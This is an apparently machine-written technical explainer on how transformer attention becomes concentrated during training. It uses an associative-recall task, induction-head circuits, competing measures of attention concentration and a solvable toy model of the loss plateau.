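# How attention concentrates on relevant tokens as transformers learn, and what it shows about their circuits

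## What does it mean for attention to concentrate on the relevant tokens?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all current large language models. It receives text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters) and, at each position, computes a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the network's parameters in many small steps to lower the loss, a number that is high when the network assigned little probability to the token that actually followed. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the architecture for machine translation. It differed from earlier designs in its reliance on attention, an operation through which each position draws information from other positions in different amounts.

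Those amounts are the attention weights. At the start of training they are nearly equal, so each position takes in roughly an even average of everything before it. In a trained transformer, many of them are close to zero and a few are close to one. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) call this concentrated pattern "sparse attention" and note that it forms at the same time as sudden gains in several abilities, including learning from examples in the prompt and recalling facts.

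### A recall task with eleven tokens

Whether attention has landed on the relevant tokens is only a clear question if the task fixes which tokens those are. Associative recall does. The network sees a list of pairs, then one item from the list again, and has to produce that item's partner. Here is a sequence of the kind on which Zucchet and colleagues trained small transformers, with five pairs and a final Z:

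Y I A X U R Z Y C A Z

The pairs are Y–I, A–X, U–R, Z–Y and C–A, so the right answer is Y. Because the pairing changes from one sequence to the next, the network can't store in its parameters that Z goes with Y and has to find it in the sequence.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Y | I | A | X | U | R | **Z** | **Y** | C | A | **Z** |
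| Role | key | value | key | value | key | value | key | value | key | value | query |
| Token just before | – | Y | I | A | X | U | R | Z | Y | C | A |

The first item of a pair is the key token, the second is the value token, and the repeated item at the end is the query token. The relevant key token is the Z at position 7, and the relevant value token is the Y at position 8.

The words "query", "key" and "value" also name vectors inside the attention mechanism. Every position has all three vectors, whatever its role in the task. For example, the value token at position 8 has a key vector, and recall depends on what that vector contains. From here on, "key token" means an item in the list, and "key vector" means the vector inside the attention mechanism.

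### Inside one attention head

The network first turns each token into a vector and adds information about its position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A standard layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Each part adds its result to the vector already at a position instead of overwriting it, and this running sum is called the residual stream. In *The Transformer Cookbook*, a manual for building transformers by hand, Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025) compare this to a program in which each line sets some variables and every later line can still use them.

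The attention part consists of several heads that run side by side. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. A head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query vector $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key vector $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value vector $v_i = W_V x_i$. The attention weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is then

$$\alpha_{i,j} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{m=1}^{i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

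where $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ is large when the two vectors point the same way. The exponential and the division, together called the softmax, turn these scores into positive shares that sum to 1. The sum stops at $i$ because language models use a causal mask: a position can draw on itself and on what came before, never on what follows. With the weights in hand, the head averages the value vectors, multiplies by an output matrix $W_O$ and adds the result to the residual stream:

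$$\text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j=1}^{i} \alpha_{i,j}\, v_j$$

Sharp attention is evidence that a network has learned something only if it falls on the right token. Without the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, even an untrained head would attend sharply. If the coordinates of the query and key vectors are independent with variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. Vaswani and colleagues used 64 dimensions per head, which makes a typical unscaled score about 8 in size, and the exponential of 8 is almost 3,000. The head would then put most of its weight on whichever token happened to score highest. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, explains the scaling as a way to avoid this, because near-total concentration early in training leaves badly scaled gradients, the signals from which the network learns.

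### Where a head looks and what it moves

In the two formulas, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ appear only in the attention weights, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ appear only in what the head writes. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its analysis of small transformers on this division, calling the query-key side the QK circuit and the output-value side the OV circuit. Since $q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j$, the product $W_Q^\top W_K$ determines which tokens the head attends to, and the product $W_O W_V$ determines what it moves from them.

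They also describe a thought experiment that illustrates this separation in networks with only attention layers. If we run such a network once, record every attention weight, and run it again with the attention weights fixed at those values, its output scores are a linear function of the input tokens. This is because all the nonlinearity is in how the network computes the attention weights.

Suppose a head at position 11 of the recall sequence gives weight 1 to position 8. The output formula reduces to $W_O W_V x_8$. We can't tell from the weight what information this vector carries from position 8 to position 11. It could be the identity of the token Y, the fact that 8 is an even position, or almost nothing, as often happens when a head finds no match and attends to the first token of the sequence (an attention sink).

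### Why a single layer falls short

Before any attention takes place, the residual stream at position 8 holds "Y, at position 8" and the stream at position 11 holds "Z, at position 11". *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the value token and the repeated key share no information at first, so a query vector made from one has nothing to match in the other.

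At position 11, a head in the first layer can match on token identity, but that leads to the other Z, at position 7, and copying from there yields Z. It can look three places back, which works for this sequence but fails when the relevant pair is elsewhere in the list. Or it can learn fixed associations between tokens. Elhage and colleagues found that one-layer attention-only networks do a good deal of this, using rules of the form "if A occurred earlier and the present token is B, make C more likely". These rules are crude even on ordinary text. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" more likely, because the attention weight depends only on A and B, and the effect on the output depends only on A and C. The rules don't help on the recall task, because its pairings are random.

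Position 8 is relevant because it follows Z, not simply because it contains Y. Y also appears at position 1, as the key token of another pair. A head that attended to position 1 and copied the token there would output the right letter in this sequence, but only by luck, because position 1 contains no information about what followed Z. If the fourth pair were Z–B instead, the head would still output Y.

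Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a one-layer transformer can solve the task only if its size is at least proportional to the length of the sequence. Size here is the number of heads times the length of the vectors times the bits of precision. With two layers, a constant number of heads and a constant vector length are enough, and only the precision has to grow, with the logarithm of the sequence length.

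Their proof uses a sequence much like the recall list: $k$ pairs in which the value tokens are arbitrary bits, one key token is a question mark, and the other key tokens are zeros, followed by a final question mark as the query. Suppose one person knows all the bits and another knows only which pair has the question mark. In a single layer, the head's output at the query is a ratio of two sums, and the bits' contribution to those sums does not depend on the marked key's position. The first person can therefore compress that contribution into a short message whose length depends on the size of the network and not on $k$. If the network solved the task, the second person could use the message to recover whichever bit the question mark picked out. But a message that lets someone recover any one of $k$ arbitrary bits must contain at least $k$ bits, so the network has to be that large.

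This is a statement about growth, so it does not rule out a wide one-layer network that handles eleven tokens. But the gap between one and two layers is large in practice. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on synthetic strings of characters. Within each string, each of a few trigger characters was always followed by the same character, but this successor changed from string to string. When the triggers were the same characters in every string, two-layer models predicted the successor with over 99% accuracy after its first appearance, compared with about 55% for one-layer models.

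### The two-layer recall circuit

With two layers, the first can supply the common information that the second needs. The computation has three steps.

**Key copying.** In the first layer, a head at position 8 attends to position 7 and writes the identity of the token there into position 8's residual stream, which now holds "Y, preceded by Z". A head with this pattern is called a previous-token head. Its attention can depend on position alone, so it does the same at every position, and the bottom row of the table above lists what it adds at each one. In the account of Bietti and colleagues, the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ keep the copied Z distinct from an ordinary Z by mapping the token's vector to a new one that is nearly perpendicular to the original. Both vectors can then share one residual stream, and later layers can read either with little interference from the other.

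In the second layer, the head computes a query vector at position 11 from that position's token, Z. It computes key vectors from the part of each residual stream that records the preceding token. Only position 8 is preceded by Z, so it gets the attention weight. Position 7 is itself a Z but gets none, because it is preceded by R.

In output copying, the head's value vector carries the token at position 8, and the head's output matrix converts it into a higher score for predicting Y.

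The second-layer head is an induction head. Elhage and colleagues, who introduced the term, describe the mechanism as a shift. The head computes its key vectors from tokens one place back, so a search for Z finds the token after Z. In their experiments, such heads appeared only in networks with at least two attention layers. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues later defined an induction head in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. It must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, and its output must raise the score of the token it attends to, which attention weights don't show.

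Other papers divide the circuit into smaller steps or extend it. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) count five computations. Two of them, attending to the previous token and copying it forward, make up the key-copying step. Another, the selection step, matches the query vector to the right key vector, and another copies the value to the output. The remaining one is routing, in which the second-layer head reads its query, key and value vectors from the correct parts of the residual stream, and it is easy to overlook. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) constructs a circuit with several copying heads in the first layer, each fetching the token a fixed number of places back, so that the second layer can match a longer stretch of context.

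Paired recall and the induction rule are similar, but they can give different answers. The rule, as Sanford and colleagues state it, returns the token that followed the latest earlier occurrence of the current token. If the query in the example were Y, the rule would return C, which follows the Y at position 8, but the correct answer for paired recall would be I, the partner of the Y at position 1. When the same letters serve as both key and value tokens, a network also has to use position, for instance by using the fact that key tokens are at odd positions.

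Elhage and colleagues mention another algorithm that could solve the same task by arithmetic on positions, if the network's residual stream contains position vectors. In the example, position 11 would first attend to the earlier Z and copy its position, 7. In the next layer, it would attend to position 8. Unlike in the circuit, position 8 would not need to attend to position 7.

### The two weights and their baselines

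If a network uses the standard circuit, two attention weights measure most of what its attention has to do on this sequence. Value-to-key attention is the first-layer weight from position 8 to position 7, and query-to-value attention is the second-layer weight from position 11 to position 8.

| | From → to | Visible tokens | Uniform weight | Ideal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-to-key attention | 8 → 7 | 8 | 1/8 = 0.125 | 1 |
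| Query-to-value attention | 11 → 8 | 11 | 1/11 ≈ 0.091 | 1 |

Training begins with weights roughly like those in the uniform column. Random vectors with many dimensions are almost perpendicular to one another, as Bietti and colleagues note, so the initial scores are all close to zero and the softmax gives each token nearly the same weight. That starting weight depends on how many tokens a position can see. With fifty pairs instead of five, the query token would start by giving each token a weight of about 1/101, so a weight of 0.1 is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the sequence.

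Uniform attention gives the circuit almost no usable information. In the first layer, position 8 would receive the identity of Z at 1/8 strength, mixed with every other token up to that point. Position 7 would hold it at 1/7 and position 11 at 2/11, both stronger, so the selection step could not single out position 8. The plain average of tokens that reaches position 11 doesn't help either, because Y, A and Z each make up 2/11 of it.

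The softmax can approach the ideal weight of 1 but never reach it. If ten other positions have equal scores and the score for position 8 is higher by $\Delta$, its weight is $1/(1 + 10e^{-\Delta})$. This weight is about 0.5 when $\Delta$ is 2.3, 0.9 when it is 4.5, and 0.99 when it is 6.9.

Researchers track these weights during training because they may show a mechanism forming while the loss curve is still flat. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025), a score for the attention pattern was rising before the loss suddenly dropped. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes attention circuits for recall that formed while recall performance did not improve.

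## How does attention change when a model learns to recall a paired item?

Zucchet and colleagues tracked both of these weights through training on a longer version of the eleven-token task. Each sequence had 32 pairs and a query, 65 tokens in all, from a vocabulary of 256. For each sequence, they drew a new random permutation of the vocabulary, which gave every token a partner. They then listed 32 different keys, each followed by its partner, and repeated one of the keys at the end as the query.

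The network was a transformer with four layers of four heads, twice the depth that the recall circuit needs. The loss depended only on the answer to the final query, and each training step used 32 sequences. (The paper's text mentions layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors inside the network, but its table of default settings lists none, so this detail is unclear.)

Accuracy stays on a plateau at first, then rises sharply. Random guessing would be right 0.4% of the time among all 256 tokens and about 3% of the time among the 32 value tokens in the list. Value-to-key attention, which appears only in layer 3, and query-to-value attention, which appears only in layer 4, rise together with accuracy. The four heads within a layer have similar curves. In their conference slides, Zucchet and colleagues call the two parts of this circuit the "copy head" and the "moving head".

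### One rise for two patterns

In the curves, key copying and selection emerge together in a single step. *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) had already reported the same joint timing in a smaller network with two layers and one head in each. Reddy's sequences had eight pairs of an item and a label, followed by a new item from the same class as one of the eight. Before the transition, attention in the first layer was uniform and the final item's attention had no clear pattern. Afterwards, tokens in the first layer attended to the token just before them, and the final item in the second layer attended to the correct label. Reddy used plain gradient descent, while Zucchet and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter. The joint rise therefore occurs with both optimisers and does not require spare layers.

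A causal mask hides the query from all earlier positions, so nothing at a value token's position indicates which pair the query will pick out. If value-to-key attention is high on average for the relevant pair, it must also be high on average for the other 31 pairs.

The two traces start at different heights, as in the eleven-token example. The query token can attend to 65 tokens, so its uniform weight is about 0.015. A value token can attend to between 2 and 64 tokens, depending on its position in the list. If the relevant pair is equally likely to be anywhere in the list, the value token's uniform weight averages about 0.063. A weight of 0.06 is therefore four times the uniform level for query-to-value attention, but it is no sign of learning for value-to-key attention.

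Key and value tokens come from the same vocabulary, so in about one in eight sequences the query token also occurs as the value token of a different pair. A head that matched only on the identity of the preceding token would then split its attention between two matches. Unless it also used position, its average query-to-value attention would level off near 0.94.

The task does not force attention to become sparse, as Zucchet and colleagues point out. In the toy regression problem from the same paper, the target depends on a single token by construction, whereas here the loss only rewards the right answer. That answer must come from one of 32 pairs, but the attention weight on the relevant token need not be near 1. Suppose the query token gives the relevant value token a weight of 0.05 and spreads the rest evenly, at about 0.015 per token. If the vectors that the head moves did not interfere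 with one another, the right token would still get the highest score, and larger output matrices could widen its lead without any change in attention. In practice, a head with a few dozen dimensions can't keep the vectors for 256 tokens fully separate, so the other tokens add noise. The trained networks concentrated their attention, which is a simple way to remove that noise.

Why the heads within a layer are so alike is an open question. One possible reason is that Zucchet and colleagues' loss covered only the final answer. In *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026), which trained two-layer transformers on a similar copying task, all the heads duplicated each other when the loss covered only the last token. But the loss can't be the full explanation, since Singh and colleagues also trained on sequences that end in a single query, and their heads emerged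 at different times and reached different strengths.

The plot of the two traces shows that the change in attention co-occurs with the rise in accuracy, as its caption says. The plot alone doesn't show that the change in attention caused the rise, because a third change in the network could have caused both. Attention weights also don't show what information a head moves. The traces don't show what layers 1 and 2 contribute either, except that neither of the two patterns forms there.

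### Six measures of concentration

The traces use the simplest measure, a single labelled weight. If $q$ is the position of the query token and $v$ that of the relevant value token, it is

$$\alpha_{q,v}$$

averaged over test sequences. The average can hide variation: a mean of 0.5 may come from a weight of 0.5 in every sequence, or from weights near 1 in half of them and near 0 in the others.

Singh and colleagues subtract the weight on a wrong answer. Their sequences contain two pairs, such as "A 0 B 1 A", where the correct label is the 0 at position 2 and the incorrect one is the 1 at position 4. They define a head's induction strength as

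$$S = \alpha_{q,\text{correct}} - \alpha_{q,\text{incorrect}} = \alpha_{5,2} - \alpha_{5,4}$$

This value is zero for uniform attention at any sequence length, so it doesn't need a separate baseline for each length. It is also zero for a head that attends equally to both labels, and for one that attends to the first token instead of the labels.

Neither measure works on ordinary text, which has no labelled pairs. Researchers who study large language models instead return to the repeated random sequences with which Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads. For $N$ tokens and one repeat of them, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, give the induction score as

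$$I = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=N+1}^{2N-1} \alpha_{i,\,i-N+1}$$

With $N = 5$, the sequence is A B C D E A B C D E. The second A, at position 6, should attend to position 2, which holds the first B. The sum leaves out the final E because the token after the first E is already part of the second copy. Bajaj and colleagues used $N = 1000$. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) takes the mean over 1,000 random sequences, so that chance associations between particular tokens average out. The score measures only the selection step, and the corresponding measure for the key-copying step is the average weight on the preceding token, $\alpha_{i,i-1}$.

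Some tasks need several tokens at once. In the experiments of *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, the network had to add neighbouring numbers in a list, so most outputs depended on two inputs. If $\Omega$ is the set of all position pairs $(i,j)$ where output $i$ needs token $j$, the share of attention on the correct set is

$$\text{APM} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega} |\alpha_{i,j}|}{\sum_{(i,j)} |\alpha_{i,j}|}$$

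The abbreviation stands for "attention progress measure". The measure uses absolute values because the main experiments used linear attention, which omits the softmax and so allows negative weights. Under softmax, when the correct set has only one token, the measure equals the labelled weight.

All of these require the researcher to know in advance where attention should go. Entropy does not:

$$H_q = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{q,j}\ln \alpha_{q,j}$$

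where $n$ is the number of visible tokens. It is 0 when all the attention is on one token and $\ln n$ when attention is uniform, so dividing by $\ln n$ gives a normalised entropy between 0 and 1. This makes it useful in a search for attention sinks, which is how *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) employs it: entropy is near zero for a sink at any position, including one that has moved away from the first token.

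Selectivity compares the weight on the target with a uniform baseline. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, defines it as

$$\text{sel} = \frac{\text{attention to the target positions}}{1/(T-k)}$$

for a context of $T$ tokens, of which $k$ are targets. Xu uses it to sort heads into types. A head belongs to the type for which its selectivity is highest if that value is at least 30, and it joins the induction circuit at 50 or the previous-token circuit at 100.

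This formula can't produce some of the values Xu reports. Attention to the targets can't exceed 1, so selectivity can't exceed $T-k$, which is 255 on Xu's test sequences of 256 tokens. But Xu reports values in the millions for some previous-token heads. Such values would make sense if the denominator were the average weight that the other tokens receive, which shrinks towards zero as attention concentrates. A selectivity of 172, which Xu reports for one induction head, corresponds to an attention weight on the targets of 0.67 under the printed formula and 0.40 under the alternative.

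Scores from different papers are hard to compare for similar reasons. Bajaj and colleagues report average induction scores between 0.26 and 0.54 for four families of language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. If these are ordinary attention weights, the average head in those models is a fairly strong induction head. Xu finds only a few heads above the threshold of 50 in models with about a billion active parameters, although that threshold corresponds to a weight of about 0.2 under the printed formula. The two papers use different models and test sequences, and perhaps calculate the scores differently.

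### The measures on four attention rows

The following example uses invented numbers for one head's attention from the query token in a 65-token recall sequence. The sequence has 32 value tokens, one of which is relevant.

- In the uniform row, every token has a weight of 1/65.
- In the "all values" row, each of the 32 value tokens has 1/32 and the other tokens have nothing.
- In the "right token" row, the relevant value token has 0.68 and each of the other 64 tokens has 0.005.
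- In the "wrong token" row, a value token from another pair has 0.936 and each of the other 64 tokens, including the relevant one, has 0.001.

| Measure | Uniform | All values | Right token | Wrong token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled weight | 0.015 | 0.031 | 0.680 | 0.001 |
| Correct minus strongest incorrect value token | 0 | 0 | 0.675 | −0.935 |
| Share on all 32 value tokens | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
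| Entropy | 4.17 | 3.47 | 1.96 | 0.50 |
| Normalised entropy | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Selectivity (printed formula) | 0.98 | 2.0 | 43.5 | 0.06 |

The wrong-token row has the lowest entropy of the four. If we measured only entropy, a head that moved from the right-token row to the wrong-token row would seem to have improved, even though it would now output the partner of a different key.

In *Counting on Thinking* (2026), language models saw letters one at a time and had to say which of two letters had appeared more often, over ten games in one conversation. In the later games, attention from the final position was more concentrated, as measured by its lower entropy. But a smaller share of it went to the current game's letters, and the models gave the correct answer a lower probability. This change happened within a conversation, not during training, but it also shows that attention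 can become more concentrated without focusing more on the relevant tokens.

The original definition does not settle how to calculate the second row of numbers. With two pairs there is only one incorrect label, but with 32 pairs there are 31. Subtracting the largest attention weight on any incorrect label gives −0.935 for the wrong-token row. Subtracting the average weight on the incorrect labels gives −0.03, which makes the head look as if it has not learned anything yet, even though it attends very strongly to the wrong token.

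The choice of target set can matter just as much. If we count attention to any value token as progress, the all-values row gets a perfect score, even though it doesn't indicate which value token is relevant. Reddy observed a similar stage, in which total attention from the final item to all the labels rose during a slow phase of learning, well before attention to the correct label did. During this phase, the network was learning to pick one of the labels in the context at random, which beats guessing among all 32 labels in the task. For the same head in the same run, a plot of total attention would show an earlier and more gradual change than a plot of attention to the correct label.

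The right-token row has a selectivity of 43.5, so the head would pass Xu's threshold of 30 but not the threshold for induction circuits. With 65 tokens, passing the induction-circuit threshold requires a weight of about 0.78, and the third threshold, 100, is impossible to reach under the printed formula. With the other denominator, the same row has a selectivity of 136 and passes all three thresholds.

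The induction score is missing from the table because calculating it requires many rows from a repeated sequence. If a head gave each successor in the first copy a weight of 0.68, its score would be 0.68.

### Why the same change can look sudden or gradual

An attention weight rises nonlinearly with its score. If the relevant token's score exceeds the equal scores of 64 other tokens by $\Delta$, its weight rises only from 0.015 to 0.10 as $\Delta$ grows from 0 to 2, but reaches 0.90 when $\Delta$ is 6.4. If $\Delta$ increases steadily during training, a plot of the weight therefore stays low, climbs and then flattens, whereas a plot of $\Delta$ is a straight line. Plotting the ratio of this weight to the combined weight of the other tokens makes changes late in training easier to see, since a rise from 0.90 to 0.99 barely shows in a plot of the weight but multiplies the ratio by 11.

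*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* measures the share of attention on the correct set. This share was already rising before the loss dropped, and it goes from near 0 to near 0.8 much more gradually than the loss falls. Whether learning looks sudden in this run therefore depends on whether one looks at attention or loss.

In the recall experiment of Zucchet and colleagues, the heads within a layer are so similar that averaging them loses little information, but averaging over all 16 heads would be misleading. If the four heads in layer 4 reached a query-to-value weight of 1 and the other twelve stayed uniform, the average would reach only 0.26, and the network would seem to have only partly learned to focus. When heads develop one after another, as Singh and colleagues found, averaging also makes several steep rises look like one longer rise.

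*Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) measures how much of the attention to labels in a prompt goes to the correct ones. The share is small when averaged over all heads, but some individual heads give the correct labels considerably more.

Averaging attention across heads can also inflate entropy. Suppose one head attends only to the relevant key token and another only to the relevant value token. Each has an entropy of 0, but their averaged row has an entropy of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The entropy of an averaged row is never lower than the average of the separate entropies, so it makes sense to compute each head's entropy before averaging. *Counting on Thinking* computes entropy only for heads that are selective for the letters in the game.

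Picking the single best head avoids the dilution, but among many heads, one may score well by chance. To estimate this effect, Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, computed selectivity for randomly chosen target positions in Pythia 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters whose developers published copies from many points in training. At each of five points in training, 99% of these random values were below about 2. The largest was 767, far above that of any real induction head, because a very concentrated head happened to favour the randomly chosen position, a naturally occurring version of the wrong-token row.

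Averaging over training runs can make a sudden transition look gradual, because networks with different random starting values go through it at different steps. If three runs jump at steps 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000, their average climbs in stages over 20,000 steps, though no single run does. Reddy avoided this by shifting the curves of six runs so that they all crossed 50% accuracy at the same point. The shifted curves were very similar, which shows that the steep rise was a property of the individual runs. However, shifting the curves removes information about when a typical run makes the jump.

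A threshold can make a gradual change look sudden. If the threshold is 50, a head whose selectivity rises from 49 to 51 between two measurements is counted as newly formed, even though it has barely changed. Xu counts eleven heads in Pythia 1B with an induction selectivity of at least 10, six at 30 and three at 50. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* uses a much lower threshold for its induction heads, five times the uniform share, so it would date their appearance earlier in the same training run.

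Accuracy thresholds raise the same issue. Zucchet and colleagues define the emergence time in the recall task as the number of steps until accuracy reaches 5%, a threshold they call arbitrary. It is just above the 3% a network would get by picking a value token at random, so it marks the beginning of the rise. A threshold of 90% would give later times, and the gap between the two times would directly measure how sudden the transition was.

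Researchers can measure attention as often as they like in small experiments, but for large language models they usually depend on checkpoints, the copies of the network that its developers saved during training. Xu used ten per model, at increasing intervals. For the strongest induction head in Pythia 1B, selectivity rose from 3.9 after 1.07 billion tokens of training text to 171.8 at the next checkpoint, after 6.29 billion. The rise could have taken a few hundred training steps or more than two thousand.

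The same paper also reports that the highest induction selectivity of any head in the model was already 125 at step 1,000, or about 2.1 billion tokens. So at least one head had crossed the threshold of 50 by a third of the token count that the coarser series suggests. In a related case, induction heads and attention sinks seem to appear together in Pythia 1B, but Xu attributes this to the spacing of the checkpoints.

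Xu is less cautious about OLMo 1B, another open language model. The share of its heads that act as attention sinks rises from 7.4% to 70.3% between two neighbouring checkpoints, which Xu calls a sharp phase transition. The checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart, about half of Pythia 1B's entire training. The rise is steep on a logarithmic scale, since the token count only a little more than doubles, but the data can't show whether the share jumped or climbed steadily between the checkpoints.

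More checkpoints help up to a point. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) tracks two smaller Pythia models through 22 checkpoints each, many of them early in training. In both models, a previous-token head's average attention weight on the preceding token rises from 0.37 at step 512 to 0.95 at step 1,000. Over the same interval, a characteristic structure appears in the head's query and key matrices. The paper concludes that neither change comes first at this checkpoint spacing, and that observation alone can't establish their order.

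## Why does attention concentrate suddenly after a long plateau?

When several changes happen between two checkpoints, the checkpoints can't show which came first. Equations can show the order if the network is simple enough to write down in full. Zucchet and colleagues designed such a network and a task that resembles recall only in that the answer depends on one token among many.

### One relevant token among many

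The task is a variant of linear regression. Each input is a sequence of $T$ random vectors $x_1, \dots, x_T$ with $d$ coordinates, and each coordinate has mean 0 and variance $1/d$. The target depends only on the last vector:

$$y^* = W^* x_T$$

The network has to learn the fixed matrix $W^*$, and the other $T-1$ vectors are noise. The network itself is an attention layer stripped down to a list of scores $a$ and a matrix $W$:

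$$y = W \sum_{i=1}^{T} \text{softmax}(a)_i\, x_i$$

In a real transformer, the scores are computed from query and key vectors, so they change with the tokens. Here each position has a single score, which is learned directly and is the same for every sequence. The network therefore has to learn which positions to attend to ($a$) and how to use the tokens at those positions ($W$).

At the start, all the scores are equal and $W$ is zero. The irrelevant positions all receive the same gradient, so their scores stay equal to one another, and a single number describes the attention pattern: the gap $\Delta$ between the relevant score and any other. $W$ only ever moves in the direction of $W^*$, so one number describes it too. This is $w$, which starts at 0 and equals $\sqrt{d}$ when $W = W^*$. The attention weight on the relevant token is

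$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + (T-1)e^{-\Delta}}$$

and the average loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{2}\left[\left(1 - \frac{\alpha w}{\sqrt{d}}\right)^2 + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2 w^2}{d(T-1)}\right]$$

The first term is the error on the relevant token, and the second is the noise that the other tokens add. Gradient descent with very small steps then moves the two numbers as follows:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{1}{d}\left[\alpha\sqrt{d} - \alpha^2 w - \frac{(1-\alpha)^2\, w}{T-1}\right]$$

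$$\frac{d\Delta}{dt} = \frac{w}{d}\,\alpha(1-\alpha)\left[\sqrt{d} - \alpha w + \frac{(1-\alpha)\, w}{T-1}\right]$$

This reduction assumes uniform attention at the start, zero initial weights, large $T$ and $d$, and no randomness from sampling the data. To see how much these assumptions matter, Zucchet and colleagues trained the full network from random weights on batches of 32 sequences, with $T$ and $d$ both 256. The loss, the attention weight and $w$ followed the two equations closely in five runs.

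### Neither part helps without the other

The error on the relevant token depends on the product of $\alpha$ and $w$. If attention stayed uniform, the best value of $w$ under the loss formula would be $\sqrt{d}$, which would lower the loss by a fraction $1/T$, or 0.2% for 512 tokens. If $W$ stayed at zero, the output would be zero wherever the network attended, so no attention pattern would be better than any other.

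The equations show how training gets out of this. At the start, $w = 0$ and $\alpha = 1/T$, which gives

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}\,T}, \qquad \frac{d\Delta}{dt} = 0$$

So $w$ moves first, but slowly, because uniform attention dilutes the relevant token by a factor of $T$. The gap has no gradient until $w$ is above zero. After that, a larger $w$ makes the gap grow faster, the larger gap raises $\alpha$, and a larger $\alpha$ makes both $w$ and the gap grow faster. In simulations with $T = 512$ and $d = 64$, $w$ was already rising while the attention weight was still flat.

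### How long the plateau lasts

To estimate the length of the plateau, Zucchet and colleagues replace the equations with straight-line approximations around the starting point. With $\lambda = 1/(\sqrt{d}\,T)$, these are

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \lambda(1 + \Delta), \qquad \frac{d\Delta}{dt} = \lambda w$$

Their solution is $w = \sinh(\lambda t)$ and $\Delta = \cosh(\lambda t) - 1$, and the loss is approximately $\frac{1}{2}(1 - \lambda \sinh(2\lambda t))$. Setting this to $1-\varepsilon$ times its initial value gives the escape time:

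$$T_\varepsilon \approx \frac{\sqrt{d}\,T}{2}\ln\left(2\varepsilon\sqrt{d}\,T\right)$$

The paper's main text omits the 2 inside the logarithm, but the appendix includes it, and solving the approximate equations confirms that it belongs there. For $T = 512$ and $d = 64$, $\sqrt{d}\,T$ is 4,096. In the simulations, the plateau counts as over when the loss has fallen to 20% of its initial value, so $\varepsilon = 0.8$. The formula then gives an escape time of about 18,000. Dividing this by the learning rate gives the number of training steps.

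This is about three times too long. The power law Zucchet and colleagues fitted to their simulations, $1.51\,T^{0.99}d^{0.49}$, gives about 5,600. The straight-line approximation gets the dependence on $T$ and $d$ nearly right, but it misses most of the acceleration because it replaces $e^\Delta$ with $1 + \Delta$.

The following calculation, which is not in the paper, keeps the exponential. While $\alpha$ is small, it is close to $e^\Delta/T$, and the equations simplify to

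$$\frac{dw}{dt} \approx \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \frac{d\Delta}{dt} \approx \frac{\alpha w}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Dividing one by the other gives $d\Delta/dw = w$, so $\Delta = w^2/2$. Then $w$ grows at the rate $e^{w^2/2}/(\sqrt{d}\,T)$, which is so fast that in this approximation it becomes infinite after a finite time:

$$t_{\text{escape}} \approx \sqrt{d}\,T\int_0^\infty e^{-w^2/2}\,dw = \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\,\sqrt{d}\,T \approx 1.25\,\sqrt{d}\,T$$

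| Estimate for $T = 512$, $d = 64$ | Escape time |
|---|---|
| Straight-line approximation, main text | 16,600 |
| Straight-line approximation, appendix | 18,000 |
| Small-attention calculation | 5,100 |
| Power law fitted to simulations | 5,600 |

The integral is the one behind the normal distribution, so the familiar 68, 95 and 99.7 per cent turn up as shares of the plateau:

| $w$ | Gap $\Delta$ | Share of escape time used | Attention on relevant token | Loss, relative to start |
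|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.002 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 68% | 0.003 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 2 | 95% | 0.014 | 99.3% |
| 3 | 4.5 | 99.7% | 0.15 | 89% |

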